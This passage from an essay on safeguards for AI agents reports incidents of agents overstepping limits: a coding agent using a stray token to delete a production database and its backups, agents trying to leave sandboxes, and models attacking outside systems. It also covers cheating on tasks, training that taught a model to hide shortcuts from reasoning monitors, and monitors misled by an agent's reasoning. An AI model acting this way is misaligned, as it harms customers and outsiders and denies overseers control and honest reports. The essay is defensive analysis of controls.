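A case in April 2026 came closer to permanent loss. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that an agent working in Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses run on. The deletion took nine seconds. The backups disappeared too, because the host, Railway, stored them in the same place as the data. The newest copy the founder could recover was three months old, according to his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

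Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo deletions they made through its website. Deletions that programs requested took effect immediately, and the agent had found an old access token on the computer that let it request one, Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog. Another customer had lost a database on 13 April through the same command the agent used, and Railway's staff replied that the deletion was permanent, according to the support thread *Postgress volume lost*. Railway eventually recovered PocketOS's data and now holds every deletion for 48 hours.

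A delay of this kind makes an irreversible action reversible if it lasts longer than the response lag. PocketOS's founder contacted Railway within ten minutes, so even an hour's delay would have been enough. For an agent that works overnight, the delay has to last until someone has read the records in the morning. Companies can also delay emails and payments, but not a reply that a customer needs at once.

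### Harm to outsiders

Autosub3's owner chose to risk its own vehicle. PocketOS's customers went through the same 30-hour outage as the company, though they had not chosen to take that risk. The owners of the 15 outside systems had not agreed to take part in Anthropic's test either.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* why this is hard for one company to fix. A company that governs every agent in a system can limit them all, but one that shares a platform with other firms depends on rules the firms have agreed on. On the open internet, it may have no authority over the other agents. The paper is mainly about interactions between agents, but a company loses control in the same way when a single agent changes someone else's data.

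Trading offers a partial answer, since American regulators made brokers control orders at the last point before the exchange. A company can likewise set limits where an agent's work leaves the company's systems, such as at the mail server or the payment account. Hosts such as Railway can also protect customers who didn't think to ask for protection, but neither measure covers every outsider.

### New versions and identical copies

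The Perseverance planner earned wider limits over hundreds of plans, while its engineers knew exactly when its software changed. AI companies replace their models every few months. Anthropic ran several of its models through simulations based on the incidents, and the results show how little one version's record reveals about another:

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the security exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox in coding work |
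|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these are not rates for ordinary use. The comparison between versions is more useful. Opus 4.8 was worse than Opus 4.7 in the security exercise but better in the coding work, so a good record on one task doesn't necessarily carry over to another either.

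Products from different companies vary even more. The testing company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated 8 per cent of the time, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Switching models could therefore make an agent much safer or much less safe, even if its owner keeps the same limits.

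Owners can keep one version for as long as the supplier allows, test each replacement on the same tasks, and return to tight limits until the replacement has its own record. A short record is weak evidence of reliability. For example, the agent that deleted 48,218 files had first completed ten tasks without failure, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent by the exact form of the 3/n rule.

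Unlike the rover's planner on Mars, an AI model may also suspect that it is being tested. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in real use. The Institute recommends gradual release, monitoring of real use and permission that developers must renew. This resembles the rover team's approach, but more of the evidence comes from real work.

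Anthropic's own tests missed the problem with Mythos 5. The company trained two versions and released the one trained without certain exercises in respecting boundaries, because employees found it more usable. The tests showed only a small decline, within normal variation. Anthropic now says leaving the exercises out was a mistake.

Spacecraft carry spare parts because two working parts rarely fail at the same time. Copies of an AI model are less useful as backups because they share everything the model has learned, including its errors. In Anthropic's tests, four separate runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company.

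Suppose 1,000 agents do similar work and each has a 1 per cent chance of misreading an instruction. If their errors are independent, about ten agents will get it wrong, and those ten will stand out from the other 990. If they all share the same error, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 are wrong, and otherwise none is. The average number of errors is the same, but when errors are shared, a second copy is useless as a check. An owner can let one agent finish and have a person inspect its work before the rest begin. A checker built on a different model may also help, and a plain program that counts deletions is more independent still.

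### The agent's own account

Reviewers of an agent's work usually have its written reasoning as well as its actions. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, found that a monitor that read this reasoning could catch far more cheating than one given only the actions and results. The method works as long as the reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally weakened that link. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning. By the end, mentions of shortcuts had fallen by 61 per cent, but the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention had risen from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

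Google's fuller safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that features of the model's answers associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the silent ones rose from 11 to 46. A reviewer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

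The run was small and did not contribute to any product. In a comparable run where the penalty was not based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The mistake is easy to make, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for making it several times.

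An agent's reasoning can also mislead a reviewer without any such training. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself an AI model, flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions during its incident, because the statements about a simulation led it to classify the activity as allowed. When researchers showed it the actions and their results without the reasoning, it flagged about half. But the same monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's incident if that model had not written about the harm it caused.

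Reviewers should read the record twice, once with the agent's explanations and once without, and investigate whatever either review flags. An admission of a mistake is strong evidence, because the agent has little incentive to make a false one. A reassurance is much weaker evidence, so reviewers should check it against the state of the computer.

### One night with the customer records

Imagine a company with 40,000 customer records, many of them duplicated or out of date. At 10 p.m. it leaves an agent to merge duplicates, correct addresses, sort customers into categories and archive those who have left. Staff return at 8 a.m. The company might set these limits:

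| Mechanism | Setting |
|---|---|
| Action envelope | The agent may read, edit, merge and archive records. It can't delete them permanently, send email or reach the backups. |
| Cumulative limits | At most 800 records archived, 2,000 merged and $50 spent on running the agent |
| Stop state | The database completes or cancels the current change, then withdraws the agent's permission to write. Customers can still use the website. |
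| Rollback | A full copy from 10 p.m. under a separate account, a log of every change, and 30 days to restore an archived record |
| Morning review | A person compares totals, reads the riskiest changes and then samples the rest. |

The database and the mail server enforce these settings, so they still apply if the agent misreads its instructions. The company should also rehearse stopping the agent, because NEAR's worst trouble came from an abort that engineers had barely tested.

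**The mistaken deletion.** The agent takes "customers who have left" to mean anyone without a purchase in the past year. About 3,000 records match, but 15 per cent of those belong to current customers on multi-year contracts. The envelope allows archiving, so it doesn't stop the agent. At one record every two seconds, the agent reaches the limit of 800 in about 27 minutes, and the database stops it. By then it has archived roughly 120 current customers. Without the limit, it would have archived all 3,000 records in an hour and 40 minutes, 450 of them wrongly.

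In the morning, the reviewer compares the archived records with the list of active contracts and finds all 120 wrongly archived records. By the sampling formula, a random sample of 40 would also have had a more than 99 per cent chance of revealing the problem, if reviewers recognise 80 per cent of the errors they read. Staff then restore the 120 records from the archive. They don't restore the full copy from 10 p.m., because that would erase orders and new addresses that customers entered overnight. The company loses little beyond most of a night's work.

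The result is worse if the agent, like the one at PocketOS, finds an administrator's forgotten token and deletes the whole database with one command. The limit of 800 doesn't prevent this because it counts only archived records. The website goes down, and only the separately held copy or any delay the host imposes can save the data. An automatic alarm should wake someone, since customers can't wait until 8 a.m. Searching for stray tokens before the run would take less work than any of this.

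**The mistaken mass email.** While sorting customers, the agent puts 6,000 of them in a category called "new". A separate marketing program, which the agent has no information about, sends everyone in that category a welcome message with a $20 voucher, for a total of $120,000. The agent itself has sent no email, so its envelope has no effect, and it could truthfully report in the morning that it had contacted nobody.

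As at Knight Capital, the limit has to apply to the last program that handles the messages before they leave the system. If the mail server allows 100 marketing messages an hour, up to 1,000 go out by 8 a.m., with vouchers worth $20,000, whereas none go out if it holds them all overnight. The reviewer then finds 6,000 messages waiting, cancels them and restores the old categories from the log. Password resets and receipts can still go through, because the server can identify them by type.

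Rollback alone would have failed here, because it could restore every record to its 10 p.m. state but couldn't retrieve a message from a customer's inbox. If faulty merges had also put one customer's details into another's email, even 100 messages would be a serious breach of privacy. A numerical cap makes sense for mistakes the company can tolerate a few times, but when a mistake can't be undone, it is better to hold the action until morning.

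### Is the comparison sound?

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos thinks established methods still determine the outcome. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he treats Anthropic's incidents mainly as failures of containment. He takes the same view of an earlier incident, in which an OpenAI test agent left its sandbox and entered the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Most of the accidents in this section support his view. A read-only account would have saved the developer's files and a delay on deletion would have spared PocketOS most of its trouble, and neither safeguard requires a theory of how AI models reason.

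Ward draws the opposite lesson. He argues that "nothing malfunctioned", because the models pursued their assigned goals through openings that nobody meant to leave. He also points out that a person could switch off whatever was supposed to stop the models at every stage. On this account, comparing an agent with a spacecraft encourages owners to prepare for random failures and to relax after a month without incidents, when they should expect the agent to keep testing its limits.

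McKerchar gave his advice about containment before Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had kept attacking despite clearer evidence. The finding doesn't refute that advice, but it means the containment has to withstand a persistent and capable program. The Hugging Face case shows that a sandbox can fail to contain one. Ward's argument is a reason to build limits as security engineers do, to withstand an intruder, rather than abandon them.

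Containment is also limited because many useful agents need access to the outside world. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the Institute had deliberately given it access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Better isolation would have prevented those actions only by removing the access the test required. The company with the customer records can avoid this problem because its mail can wait until morning. If it wanted the agent to answer customers' questions at 3 a.m., it would have to let some messages go out before anyone had read them, and limiting the number of messages would not make them more accurate.
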